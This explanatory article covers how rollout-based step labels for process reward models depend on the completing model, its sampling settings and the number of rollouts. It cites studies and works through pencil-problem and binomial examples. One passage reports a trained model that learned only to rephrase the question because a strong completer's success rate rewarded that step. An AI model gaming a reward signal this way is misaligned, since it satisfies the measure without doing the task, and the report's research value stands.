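# How Monte Carlo step labels depend on the model that completes the solution

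## What a rollout-based step label measures

A language model usually writes its solution to a mathematics problem as a series of steps, each a line or a short paragraph, followed by a final answer. The final answer is quick to check against the correct one. Checking the steps takes longer, but it is necessary because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Researchers therefore train *reward models* to score solutions. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score, while a process reward model (PRM) scores each step.

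The simplest use of such scores is best-of-N: a model writes N solutions to the same problem, the reward model scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. A PRM can also work on unfinished solutions. In beam search the model proposes several next steps, the PRM scores each, and only the most promising partial solutions go forward. In reinforcement learning the step scores act as rewards while the model trains. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, let both kinds of reward model choose among 100 solutions per question on recent science and mathematics exams. The PRM's choice was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome model's 63.8%. (The two had learned from different data, so the gap is not a clean comparison.)

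A PRM learns from labelled steps. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and for most of the project the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Other researchers train PRMs on it and compare their automatic labels with its human ones.

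Labels like these are expensive to collect. OpenAI screened its labellers with 30 questions, accepted only those who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of them, and kept testing them so it could drop those whose work got worse. At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used only grade-school word problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, but they still discarded about a fifth of their annotations, which left 1,560 labelled solutions.

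### Counting successes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, replaced the labellers with sampling. Their procedure needs only a written solution, the known final answer and a language model:

1. Cut the solution after the step in question. The problem together with the steps so far is the *prefix*.
2. Give the prefix to a model, the *completer*, and let it finish the solution N separate times. Each attempt is a *rollout*.
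3. Compare the final answer of each rollout with the known answer, and count the K that match.
4. Move the cut to the next step and repeat.

Nobody reads the steps to label them. Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model, Llemma-7B, as completer with N = 8, and labelled about 170,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 270,000 to problems from MATH (competition problems). Eight rollouts is still a common choice. For example, *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (2025) uses 15 solutions per problem and 8 rollouts from each prefix. The method has also spread beyond mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies it to writing software tests that expose bugs. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46.

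The fraction K/N estimates a probability. Write *h* for the prefix and π for the completer, regarded as a *policy*, that is, a rule for choosing the next step. Then the success probability is

q(h, π) = P(the final answer is correct, given that π continues from h).

Each rollout is one draw that succeeds with probability q, so K/N equals q on average and gets closer to it as N grows. With step labels, the return is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so q is what reinforcement learning calls the *value* of a state under a policy π. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the standard "Monte Carlo" estimator of this value as the average of the returns that follow visits to the state. It states that this average converges to the expected return under π if π produced the samples.

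A rollout-based step label is defined relative to the completer π. More rollouts bring the label closer to π's success probability q, but q still depends on the completer as well as the step. π includes the sampling method as well as the model's weights. A completer that always picks its most likely next word writes the same continuation every time from a given prefix, so its q is exactly 0 or 1. With random sampling, the same weights can have a q anywhere in between.

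The label's dependence on π, the model that completes the solution, is easy to miss because the notation often omits it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) writes the success probability as a function of the problem and the steps so far, with no symbol for the completing model. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) include the language model in their definition. They also point out that success depends on the model and the inference method, but a PRM receives neither as input.

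### One step, two labels

A small example shows how much can hang on π. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and 5 single pencils, at 15 cents a pencil. What does it pay? The answer is 89 × 15 cents, or $13.35. One solution begins, correctly, "The boxes hold 7 × 12 = 84 pencils." Another begins "The boxes hold 7 × 12 = 74 pencils." Completer A is a small model that is shaky at multiplication and never looks back. Completer B is a large model that often rechecks earlier lines. Suppose that each writes 8 rollouts from each prefix, with these (invented) results:

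| First step | Successes of A | Successes of B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 (correct) | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 7 × 12 = 74 (wrong) | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

From the correct step, A reaches 89 pencils every time but miscalculates 89 × 15 in five rollouts. From the wrong step, it continues with 79 pencils and cannot reach the right answer. In six rollouts from the wrong step, B corrects 7 × 12 to 84 and reaches the right answer, $13.35. A rollout that reaches the right answer despite an error in the prefix is called a *repair*.

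The wrong step thus gets a label of 0 from A and 0.75 from B. The labels still disagree after conversion to yes or no. Under the common rule that one successful completion is enough for a yes, the step gets a no from A and a yes from B. If the labels from both completers were pooled, B's label for the wrong step (0.75) would be higher than A's label for the correct one (0.375).

### Is the dependence a defect?

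All four entries in the table are good estimates of q. Whether they are good step labels depends on what a step label is for, and researchers disagree about that.

Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer", arguing that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. By that definition, B's label for the wrong step is correct, since B does reach the answer from there. But they also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and reported that the automatic yes-or-no labels, made with a larger completer and 4 rollouts, were 86% accurate. That check only makes sense if potential is a stand-in for correctness. The paper therefore aims to measure both potential and correctness, which seldom conflict on easy problems.

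Uesato and colleagues noted that a policy that picks steps by an outcome-trained score maximises the estimated chance of eventually reaching the right answer, whereas one that uses a score trained on human step labels maximises the estimated chance that the steps so far are correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to two kinds of model. In the paper's terms, a process reward model (PRM) judges whether the current step is correct, while a value model predicts how likely the solution is to succeed later. On this account, anyone who trains a "PRM" on rollout labels has largely trained a value model.

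Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, take the strictest view. They argue that correctness belongs to the reasoning itself and "should be invariant to policy choice", so whatever changes with π is noise. They divide this noise into false positives, where a wrong step gets credit because the completer repairs it, and false negatives, where a correct step is marked down because the completer fails after it. B's label for 7 × 12 = 74 is a false positive in this sense. A completer that could not multiply 89 by 15 at all would produce a false negative for 7 × 12 = 84.

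*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Xie et al., 2026) appears to describe a different quantity from q, not just a cleaner measurement of it. The paper defines correctness for prefixes without mentioning a policy, and its definition implies that a prefix that has gone wrong stays wrong however the solution continues. A correctness label can therefore change only once along a solution, whereas success probability can fall and then recover. After "7 × 12 = 74", B's estimated chance of success is 0.75; if the next line reads "in fact 7 × 12 is 84", it goes back up to about 1. Running more rollouts would not remove this difference.

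Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that step rewards should help a model find correct final answers, not mainly measure mathematical correctness, because the model may need to take trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach those answers. They score a step by how much it changes q, and they choose a completer that differs from the model they want to improve, which makes the dependence on π a setting to tune. Beam search with their scores was over 8% more accurate than picking among finished solutions with an outcome reward model. This is good evidence that policy-relative scores help search, but because the comparison is with outcome models, it doesn't show whether correctness labels would have helped as much.

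The disagreement is partly about what "process reward model" (PRM) means. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that some researchers define PRMs as value functions and others as judges of step correctness, and it adopts the second definition. For agents, meaning models that act over many turns in pursuit of a goal, *AgentPRM* (2025) uses expected future success. The difference between the two aims also appears in measurements, but detecting it requires a test of correctness that does not depend on final answers.

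The usual benchmark is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the earliest wrong step or found none, and the model under test must do the same. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, 2ab/(a + b), where *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies exactly the right step and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts as sound. A model that accepts every solution has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0. Testing a PRM this way requires a cut-off, such as the 0.5 used in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), and the first step that scores below it counts as the PRM's answer. The benchmark also has a selection bias, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions when too few of their annotators, all with doctoral-level mathematics, could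 agree. The discarded solutions may well have been the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on labels from different sources and ran them on both kinds of test, best-of-8 over seven benchmarks and ProcessBench:

| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, their own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Rollouts, the Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
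| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

They stress that their own rollout labels come first on best-of-8 but behind both judge and human labels on ProcessBench, while human labels show the opposite pattern. The best-of-8 results are weak evidence because their spread is under two points, the Math-Shepherd labels come last on both tests, and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%, better than every PRM in the table. The ProcessBench results are much stronger evidence. The fairest comparison there is between the first and third rows, which use the same 860,000 solutions and differ only in how they were labelled. The rollout labels score 6.4 points lower.

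The PRM trained on Zhang and colleagues' rollout labels beat the one trained on human labels on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, 74.0 to 68.2, but scored 19.8 against 44.3 on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. This is probably because rollout labels are based on counting correct final answers, which is a decent test of the reasoning only where a correct answer nearly always means sound reasoning. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems and 51.8% of those to Omni-MATH problems.

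### Search and error-finding

If a team wants to guide one model's search, q is the natural thing to measure, as long as the completer is the *target policy*, the model whose solutions the scores will guide. A correct step doesn't help this model if it can't continue from there to the right answer, and a wrong step that it reliably repairs only adds a few lines to the solution. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) uses a value model for this kind of guidance. The value model learns from final answers rather than from rollouts at each step, but it estimates the same quantity. With its guidance, the share of correct solutions among those sampled on GSM8K rose from under 35% to over 65%.

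If the team wants to find mistakes, it doesn't matter whether some model could have recovered from them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of teaching, where a student needs correct steps as well as the correct answer. A score that ignores repaired errors will miss the solutions that most need to be caught, those that reach the right answer despite a flawed step.

The aim also determines how to use the scores. Best-of-N requires reducing the step scores to a single number per solution. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, it makes sense to multiply them, as Lightman and colleagues do, to get the probability that every step is correct. If each score is an estimate of q, multiplying them counts the same chance of success repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the last step's score in that case, and in their tests it beat both the product and the minimum for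 PRMs trained on rollout labels.

The two uses are not strictly separate. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on human correctness labels, and it was very good at best-of-N. Using rollout labels to judge correctness is riskier, because the two coincide only if the completer finishes every correct prefix successfully and never repairs a wrong one. A habit of rechecking earlier lines helps a model finish correct prefixes, but it also makes the model more likely to repair wrong ones.

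## How the choice of completer shifts the labels

Weak completers tend to produce false negative labels, and strong ones false positives. If the first three steps of a solution are correct, a weak completer that starts after the third step still has to finish the problem. It may make an algebra mistake or pick a method it can't carry through, and those errors count against the correct third step.

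A strong completer easily reaches the correct answer from the third step, but it may well also repair the error in the fourth, so the wrong step gets credit. A wrong step can also get credit by luck, when a second error cancels the first or the mistake doesn't affect the final answer, but it is repairs that become more common as the completer gets stronger.

### Two numbers for each completer

A simple model captures most of this. For a given completer and problem, let *a* be the probability of success after a correct step and *r* the probability of success after a wrong one. As in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, a step counts as wrong if there is an error anywhere in the prefix ending at that step, because later steps inherit earlier errors.

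Correct steps then get an average label of *a* and wrong steps an average label of *r*. The labels separate the two only through the gap, *a* − *r*. Here are three invented completers on the same problem:

| Completer | *a* | *r* | Gap | Average successes in 8, correct step | Average successes in 8, wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
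| Strong | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

With the weak completer, 61% of correct steps and 92% of wrong ones get no successes in eight rollouts. With the strong completer, 85% of correct steps and 43% of wrong ones get eight successes. In both cases, a single label is weak evidence about the step. The middling completer is worse at math than the strong one but produces far better labels.

A completer that starts from a wrong step has to correct the error and then finish the problem. If it catches and fixes the error with probability *c*, then, ignoring luck, *r* is roughly *c* × *a*, and the gap is *a*(1 − *c*). For the strong completer in the table *c* is about 0.92, and for the middling one about 0.19. The gap is largest when *a* is high and *c* is low, so middling strength isn't valuable in itself. The best labeller of errors would be a model that can solve the problem easily but accepts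 the steps it is given without checking them. Such models are hard to find, because models that solve problems well also tend to check the steps.

Setlur and colleagues found the same gap in work on reinforcement learning. They argue that a very capable completer succeeds from any step and a very poor one from none, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad. They showed this first in a toy task, where a model had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols and a completer of adjustable strength supplied extra rewards for progress. The model started with a strength of 5, and the rewards helped only when the completer's strength was between 8 and 15 on the same scale. Outside that range, the completer's chance of success hardly changed from one step to the next, so there was almost no progress to reward.

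A real completer's *a* and *r* vary from problem to problem, which matters when someone pools labels across problems. Suppose a completer has *a* = 0.10 on an Olympiad problem and *r* = 0.40 on a school problem. Its gap may be positive on both, yet the wrong step on the school problem gets a higher label than the correct step on the Olympiad problem. Within a solution, *a* tends to rise as less work remains, and *r* should fall as more steps build on the error.

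### An early audit on school problems

Wang and colleagues also used the 160 GSM8K steps they labelled by hand in 2023 to compare completers. The 86% accuracy came from LLaMA2-70B, which they had fine-tuned on MetaMATH, an enlarged set of worked solutions. With the same 4 rollouts per step, the 13-billion-parameter version reached 85.0%. One percentage point of 160 steps is fewer than two steps, so the difference is too small to rank the two models. However, the cross-entropy loss between automatic and human labels was lower for larger completers.

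An older labelling method, included for comparison, needs no rollouts. It counts a step as correct if the step follows from, or has the same numbers as, some step in a reference solution. The versions tested were between 61% and 76% accurate, clearly worse than sampling, at least on problems this easy.

The 70B model's labels became less accurate when Wang and colleagues used more than 4 rollouts, because with more attempts, a wrong step is more likely to lead to a correct answer by accident. So *r* was above zero even in this case.

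Wang and colleagues also trained one LLaMA2-70B completer on the full GSM8K training set and another on the same set without the questions in the audit. The second produced much worse labels, and they inferred that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance. Training on a question raises *a*, and for these models on these problems the gain evidently outweighed any rise in *r*. The advice is risky with a stronger model, because a completer that has memorized the answer can write it down whatever the prefix contains, which raises *r* towards *a*.

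The audit's findings apply to completers whose main difficulty was finishing a solution at all. The problems were easy, and the models trained on sequences of at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which leaves little room for revising earlier steps.

### Labels that come too early or too late

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used harder problems to study where in a solution the labels go wrong. They tested four completers on the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Alibaba's mathematical models Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, all in their instruction-tuned ("Instruct") versions. Each completer first attempted every problem 16 times from scratch. The share of correct answers estimates its *solve rate*, which Ding and colleagues call self-confidence. The completer then wrote 8 rollouts from each step of the existing solutions. A step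 counted as correct if at least one rollout succeeded, and the first step with no successful rollout served as the completer's estimate of where the first error occurred.

Guesses that came too early clustered on problems the completer rarely solved. The two-number model explains why. If *a* is 0.1, all eight rollouts from a correct step fail 43% of the time. When a solution has three correct steps before its error, this happens on at least one of them about 80% of the time, so the guess comes too early.

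Guesses that came too late were spread fairly evenly over easy and hard problems for the Llama model, but for the more capable Qwen model they clustered on problems it usually solved. This clustering is a sign that the completer was repairing wrong steps. If *r* is 0.3, a wrong step still gets at least one success in eight rollouts 94% of the time, so the label stays "correct" until later steps have built so much on the error that the completer can no longer recover. Consistent with this, Ding and colleagues found that late guesses on problems with high solve rates usually missed by a step or two.

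Before any correction, the labels were wrong about the first error in 56.2% of solutions for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These results look far worse than Wang and colleagues' 86% accuracy partly because the problems were much harder and partly because the measure is stricter, since one wrong label can make a whole solution count as wrong. A completer that labelled each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, would get every label right in only 60% of ten-step solutions.

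Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty, because a model that is too weak fails from every prefix and one that is too strong succeeds from every prefix. Their data support the warning about weak completers better than the warning about strong ones. Most correct guesses were on problems with high solve rates, and the overall share of wrong guesses was lower there, even for Qwen. A completer's judgment that a whole solution had no errors was also much more reliable on problems it solved at least three quarters of the time than on those it solved at most a quarter of the time. It seems that with these four small models, *r* rarely came close enough to *a* to ruin the labels on easy problems.

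The warning about strong completers is still worth keeping, because the solve rate carries no direct information about *r*. It is the success probability from the bare problem, which is a prefix without errors, so it stands in only for *a*. A 95% solve rate is good for the labels if the completer treats wrong steps as correct, but bad for them if it fixes those steps. Finding out which it does requires rollouts from steps known to be wrong.

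### Seven completers on the same steps

If size decided the matter, it should show in a comparison by Xie and colleagues (2026). They had seven completers label steps from the PRM800K test set, whose human labels provide the standard. A step again counted as correct if any rollout succeeded. All seven models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, but four come from its mathematical line and three from its general one. These are the results before any correction:

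| Completer | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B (base) | 0.655 | 0.698 |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Math-7B (base) | 0.646 | 0.674 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 |
| General 7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 |
| General 14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 |
| General 32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 |

All four mathematical models beat all three general ones on both measures. Within each group, larger models don't consistently score higher. The general 32B model does no better on F1 than the 14B, and the mathematical 7B base model scores below the 1.5B one. Across the whole table, the smallest model has the highest F1 and the largest is close to the bottom.

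The completers' accuracies span only 5.5 points, while their F1 scores span 17.7. So the completers get a similar number of labels wrong, but they make different kinds of mistake. Xie and colleagues used a 7B model to identify successful rollouts in which a later step explicitly corrected the step under test. Removing those rollouts raised F1 by 13 to 16 points for the general models but by only 3 to 7 for the mathematical ones. Removing successes can only turn a "correct" label into a "wrong" one, so the improvement must come from wrong steps that had been labelled "correct", and the general models had produced many more such labels.

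The general models seem unlikely to be better at mathematics, which would give them a higher *r*. Ding and colleagues measured Math-7B-Instruct at 83.6% on MATH when it gave its single most likely answer, and Xie and colleagues measured the general 14B model at 78.0%. The tests were separate, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't suggest that the general model is the better solver. Its lower F1 must then come from a greater tendency to repair, *c* in the formula above.

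It is less clear why general models repair more. One possible reason is that they are less likely to continue from the prefix. A model trained mainly to write out mathematical solutions will tend to continue in the prefix's style, while a model trained as a general assistant may restate the problem and start again, in which case the prefix hardly matters and *r* is close to *a*. Another possible reason is that the models were trained on different problems. Xie and colleagues' figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and all seven completers come from the same developer, so the pattern may not hold for other model families.

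Agreement with the human labels is low across the whole table. Even the best completers agree on only two steps out of three. Choosing a better completer removes some of the disagreement, but most of it remains.

### Completers that revise their own work

Since late 2024 many developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write long trains of thought, with false starts and corrections, before they answer. These models solve far more problems than their predecessors, so *a* is high. They also habitually correct mistakes, which makes them poor labellers because they can reach the right answer even after a wrong step.

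Yang, He and colleagues (2025) studied such models as completers in *Beyond the First Error*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 long solutions of this kind, then used both to label the steps of the same 1,000 solutions, which the Qwen model had written. The two completers gave the same yes-or-no label to 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on solutions with more steps. Agreement of 79% is weaker than it sounds, because two labellers who each said yes to 80% of steps at random would agree on 68%.

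The disagreement shows that the labels depend on the completer, but not that repairs are the cause, since a completer that often fails after correct steps would also disagree with one that doesn't. Yang and colleagues blame both problems. They also trained reward models on the same solutions, labeled either by rollouts or by a language model that judged each step. Choosing among 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, the reward model trained on rollout labels was right 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on the judge's labels 78.6%. However, the judge was a reasoning model and the completer a fine-tuned 7B model, so some of the difference may come from the judge being the stronger model.

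Long solutions also make it less clear which steps count as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* treats a prefix as wrong even after the solution corrects its error. By then the success probability is back at about *a*, so no completer can produce a gap there. Yang and colleagues instead count a step as correct again if it corrects an earlier mistake or starts a new approach free of errors. Anyone who measures *r* on long solutions has to choose a rule first, and the sensible choice is to count only errors that have not been corrected.

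*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that reasoning models often recover from mistakes. The researchers sampled 64 solutions per question and kept the questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. They then had the model answer from its first reasoning step alone, and classed the step as incorrect if that answer was wrong. After an incorrect first step, the final answer was likely to be wrong too, and they conclude that the self-correction ability of reasoning models "appears to be overstated". Part of this may reflect difficulty, since hard questions produce both bad first steps and bad final answers. A wrong approach in the first step is also probably harder to notice than an arithmetic error.

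Even if the finding is taken at face value, self-correction can be unreliable as a way to solve problems and still common enough to spoil step labels. A completer that fails 70% of the time after a wrong step has an *r* of 0.3. As in Ding and colleagues' study, that is enough for the step to be labeled "correct" 94% of the time when one success in eight completions suffices.

Researchers can measure *r* directly by having a model continue from partway through a wrong solution. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) did this with 131 MATH questions that every model in its comparison sometimes answered correctly and sometimes not. It cut one wrong solution per question and model at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. This shows how *r* changes as the error develops. The paper aimed to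 improve recovery from early mistakes, and trained a model on prefixes of failed solutions to do so. Training like this can give a new version of a familiar model a higher *r* than the old one, in which case the two versions will give different labels to the same steps.

Long rollouts also take a lot of computing time. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours to label nearly a million steps with 8 rollouts each, or 1.4 GPU-minutes per step.

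### Everything that changes a rollout changes the label

Besides the model's weights, *a* and *r* depend on every setting of the procedure that turns a prefix into a final answer.

**Sampling.** Setlur and colleagues built completers of different strengths from one model, without changing its weights, by sampling K continuations and keeping the best. If a correct continuation is always chosen when there is one, this raises a success probability of q to 1 − (1 − q)^K. For a completer with *a* = 0.30 and *r* = 0.05, the gap is 0.25. With K = 4 the values become 0.76 and 0.19, and the gap grows to 0.57. With K = 32 they become 1.00 and 0.81, and the gap shrinks to 0.19. In their experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, search worked best with completers built from four continuations, better than with two or thirty-two.

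Temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely words, matters for a similar reason. Ding and colleagues sampled all their rollouts at temperature 0.7 and restricted each choice to the most likely words that together make up 80% of the probability. But some of the solutions they labelled came from the same models at temperature 1.0 with no such restriction. The labels on those solutions therefore estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer under more conservative sampling than was used to write them.

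**Token limit.** A rollout that reaches the token limit before stating an answer counts as a failure. In Yang and colleagues' tests, solutions averaged 2,339 tokens on GSM8K and 12,908 on problems from AIME, an American competition. A limit of 4,096 would do little harm on GSM8K but would cut off a typical AIME solution long before its end. The labels of correct early steps would be affected most, because the completer still has most of the solution to write. A limit could also lower *r*, since going back to fix an error takes extra tokens. It might even widen the gap if it leaves enough room for a direct solution but not for a correction, though this shouldn't be assumed without measuring it.

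**Prompt.** *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts a bad thought at the start of a model's reasoning and leaves the reasoning section open so that the model can reconsider. It measures recovery by comparing performance with and without the inserted thought. If the section were closed and the model had to answer at once, it would have much less opportunity to correct the error. Other details of the prompt also affect recovery, such as whether the prefix appears as the model's own unfinished work or as someone else's solution, and whether the instructions invite the model to check it.

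**Tools.** In the pencil problem, completer A failed after the correct first step only because it couldn't reliably multiply 89 by 15. With a calculator for that one product, it succeeds every time from the correct step. From the wrong step it still multiplies 79 by 15, gets $11.85 and fails. The gap between the two steps' success rates rises from 0.375 to 1, the largest possible. If A instead writes a program that solves the whole problem from the beginning, it also recomputes 7 × 12 and succeeds from both steps, so the gap disappears.

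Labels are therefore hard to reuse without a record of these settings. A later user can't tell from the model's name alone which success probability the labels estimate.

### Choosing a completer for the job

If the scores are meant to predict a particular model's success, that model should complete the solutions, with the same prompt, sampling settings and limits it will have when deployed. The gap between *a* and *r* doesn't matter for this purpose. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, point out that developers often collect labels with a strong model and then use the scores to guide a weaker one, so the scores overestimate the weaker model's chances of success.

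Training a model, or guiding its search, by how much each step improves the odds of success requires a different kind of completer, one that can tell the model's good steps from its bad ones. Setlur and colleagues recommend a completer that does this better than the model itself without ranking the steps too differently. They suggest starting with the four-continuation version of the same model. The completer need not be a stronger model. In their search experiments, a 27B model did better with a 9B completer than with itself as the completer, and in reinforcement learning a 2B completer was the best choice for both a 2B and a 9B model. Too strong a completer harmed training. When they rewarded steps by a strong completer's success probability, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question, since the completer could solve the problem from there.

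Setlur and colleagues also warn against using the model in training as its own completer. They show that if the reward for a step is the change in the model's own success probability, the training update is the same as with rewards for final answers alone. This warning doesn't rule out other ways of using the model's own rollouts. *ProcessThinker* (2026) reports good results on questions about videos with a model that completes its own solutions. It averages the success rates over all the prefixes of a solution, so a solution with a wrong final answer still gets some reward for a promising start. Accuracy over four benchmarks averaged 59.7% with this reward alone and 57.9% when the researchers combined it with a reward for the final answer.

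For finding errors, the completer should have a high *a* and a low *r*. The evidence so far favours using a model specialised in mathematics that writes short, direct solutions, on problems it usually solves. A general assistant several times larger may well be worse, and a long-reasoning model is a doubtful choice even if its answers are good. Dropping the problems that the completer rarely solves removes many of the false negatives but doesn't prevent repairs.

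A small trial can settle the choice of completer better than any rule about model size. The trial uses 50 solutions in which people have marked the first error, excluding those where the very first step is wrong. Each completer runs 8 rollouts from just before the error and 8 from just after it, or 800 in total. The two success rates estimate *a* and *r* on the same problems, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The solutions should resemble the ones to be labelled, and the answers should preferably be new to the completer, because a remembered answer raises both rates. If the two rates are close, the completer is unsuitable for finding errors on those problems, whatever its solve rate.

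## How many rollouts the estimate needs

The completer and its settings fix q for every prefix, so the remaining choice is how many rollouts to use to estimate it. The usual eight estimate q only roughly for a single step. More rollouts improve the estimate but can make yes-or-no labels worse.

### The error in one label

Rollouts from the same prefix are independent draws with the same chance of success, so the count K follows a binomial distribution. A single rollout has variance q(1 − q). The sum of N rollouts has N times that variance, and dividing the count by N divides the variance by N². The fraction K/N therefore has variance q(1 − q)/N, and its standard error, or typical distance from q, is

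√(q(1 − q)/N).

With q = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is 0.18. A completer that succeeds from a step half the time will get at most 2 or at least 6 successes out of 8 in 29% of cases. The standard error falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. A 95% margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about 96 rollouts at q = 0.5, or about 35 at q = 0.1 or 0.9.

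Comparing two prefixes takes more rollouts than estimating one, because both estimates contain error. Suppose one prefix has q = 0.6 and the other q = 0.5. With N rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is √((0.24 + 0.25)/N) = 0.7/√N. For the true difference of 0.1 to equal 1.96 standard errors, each prefix needs 188 rollouts. Even then, the observed difference falls short of significance half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 385 rollouts each. With eight rollouts each, the better prefix gets the higher count 56% of the time, ties 18% of the time, and otherwise gets the lower count.

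These figures matter most to someone who acts on individual labels. They matter less for training a PRM on soft labels, where the training target is the fraction K/N itself. The sampling error of K/N is zero on average, so a model that learns from hundreds of thousands of prefixes averages much of it out. The value model OVM, which learns from final answers alone, in effect needs only one rollout per prefix. With a fixed number of rollouts, labeling more prefixes may well be better than labeling each one more precisely. Hard labels, which turn the count into a yes or a no, don't have this advantage because their errors can be biased.

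### When every rollout fails

Under the common "at least one success" rule, a correct step gets a no only if all its rollouts fail. Each fails with probability 1 − q, so the chance that all of them do is

(1 − q)^N.

If the model completing the solution reaches the correct answer from a given step with probability q, then all N independent rollouts from that step fail with probability (1 − q)^N. At q = 0.1, this probability is 43% for N = 8 and 3% for N = 32. Getting it below 5% takes about 3/q rollouts, which is 29 at q = 0.1 and 299 at q = 0.01.

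Bayes' rule gives a probability distribution for q given the count. If all values of q are equally likely beforehand, then after k successes in N rollouts q follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k. For no successes in eight rollouts this is Beta(1, 9), which has density 9(1 − q)^8 and mean 0.1. There is a 39% chance that q is above 0.1 and a 95% chance that it is below about 0.28. After no successes in 32 rollouts, the chance that q exceeds 0.1 drops to 3%.

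With so few rollouts, the conclusion depends on how likely a low q was before sampling. If the completer solves the problem from scratch nine times in ten, q is unlikely to be as low as 0.1 after a correct step. Eight failures are then much stronger evidence of an error than they would be on a problem it solves one time in ten.

### Why more rollouts can make labels worse

More rollouts bring K/N closer to q, but they don't bring q closer to correctness. Under the "at least one success" rule they also turn more repaired steps into yeses. The table compares a correct step that the completer finishes 30% of the time with a wrong step that it repairs 10% of the time:

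| Rollouts | Correct step gets a yes | Wrong step gets a yes | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76% | 34% | 42 |
| 8 | 94% | 57% | 37 |
| 16 | over 99% | 81% | 18 |
| 32 | over 99% | 97% | 3 |

By eight rollouts, the correct step's chance of getting a yes can barely rise further, while the wrong step's can still rise a lot. The difference between them peaks at five rollouts. With enough rollouts, any step with a q above zero gets a yes, which fits the decline that Wang and colleagues found in their audit beyond four rollouts. The yes-or-no rule discards information from the extra rollouts that the fraction K/N keeps. As N grows, K/N settles near 0.3 for the correct step and 0.1 for the wrong one, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

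A yes based on one success in 16 deserves less trust than a yes based on 12. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) formalize this for labels on problems with images in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*. They start from a general Beta(a, b) distribution for q, which k successes in N rollouts update to Beta(a + k, b + N − k). They call a step unreliable if its q is below a chosen threshold, and show that the probability of this falls with every additional success. For example, if N = 16, all values of q are equally likely beforehand and the threshold is 0.2, the probability that q is below the threshold is 88% after one success, 24% after four and 0.3% after eight.

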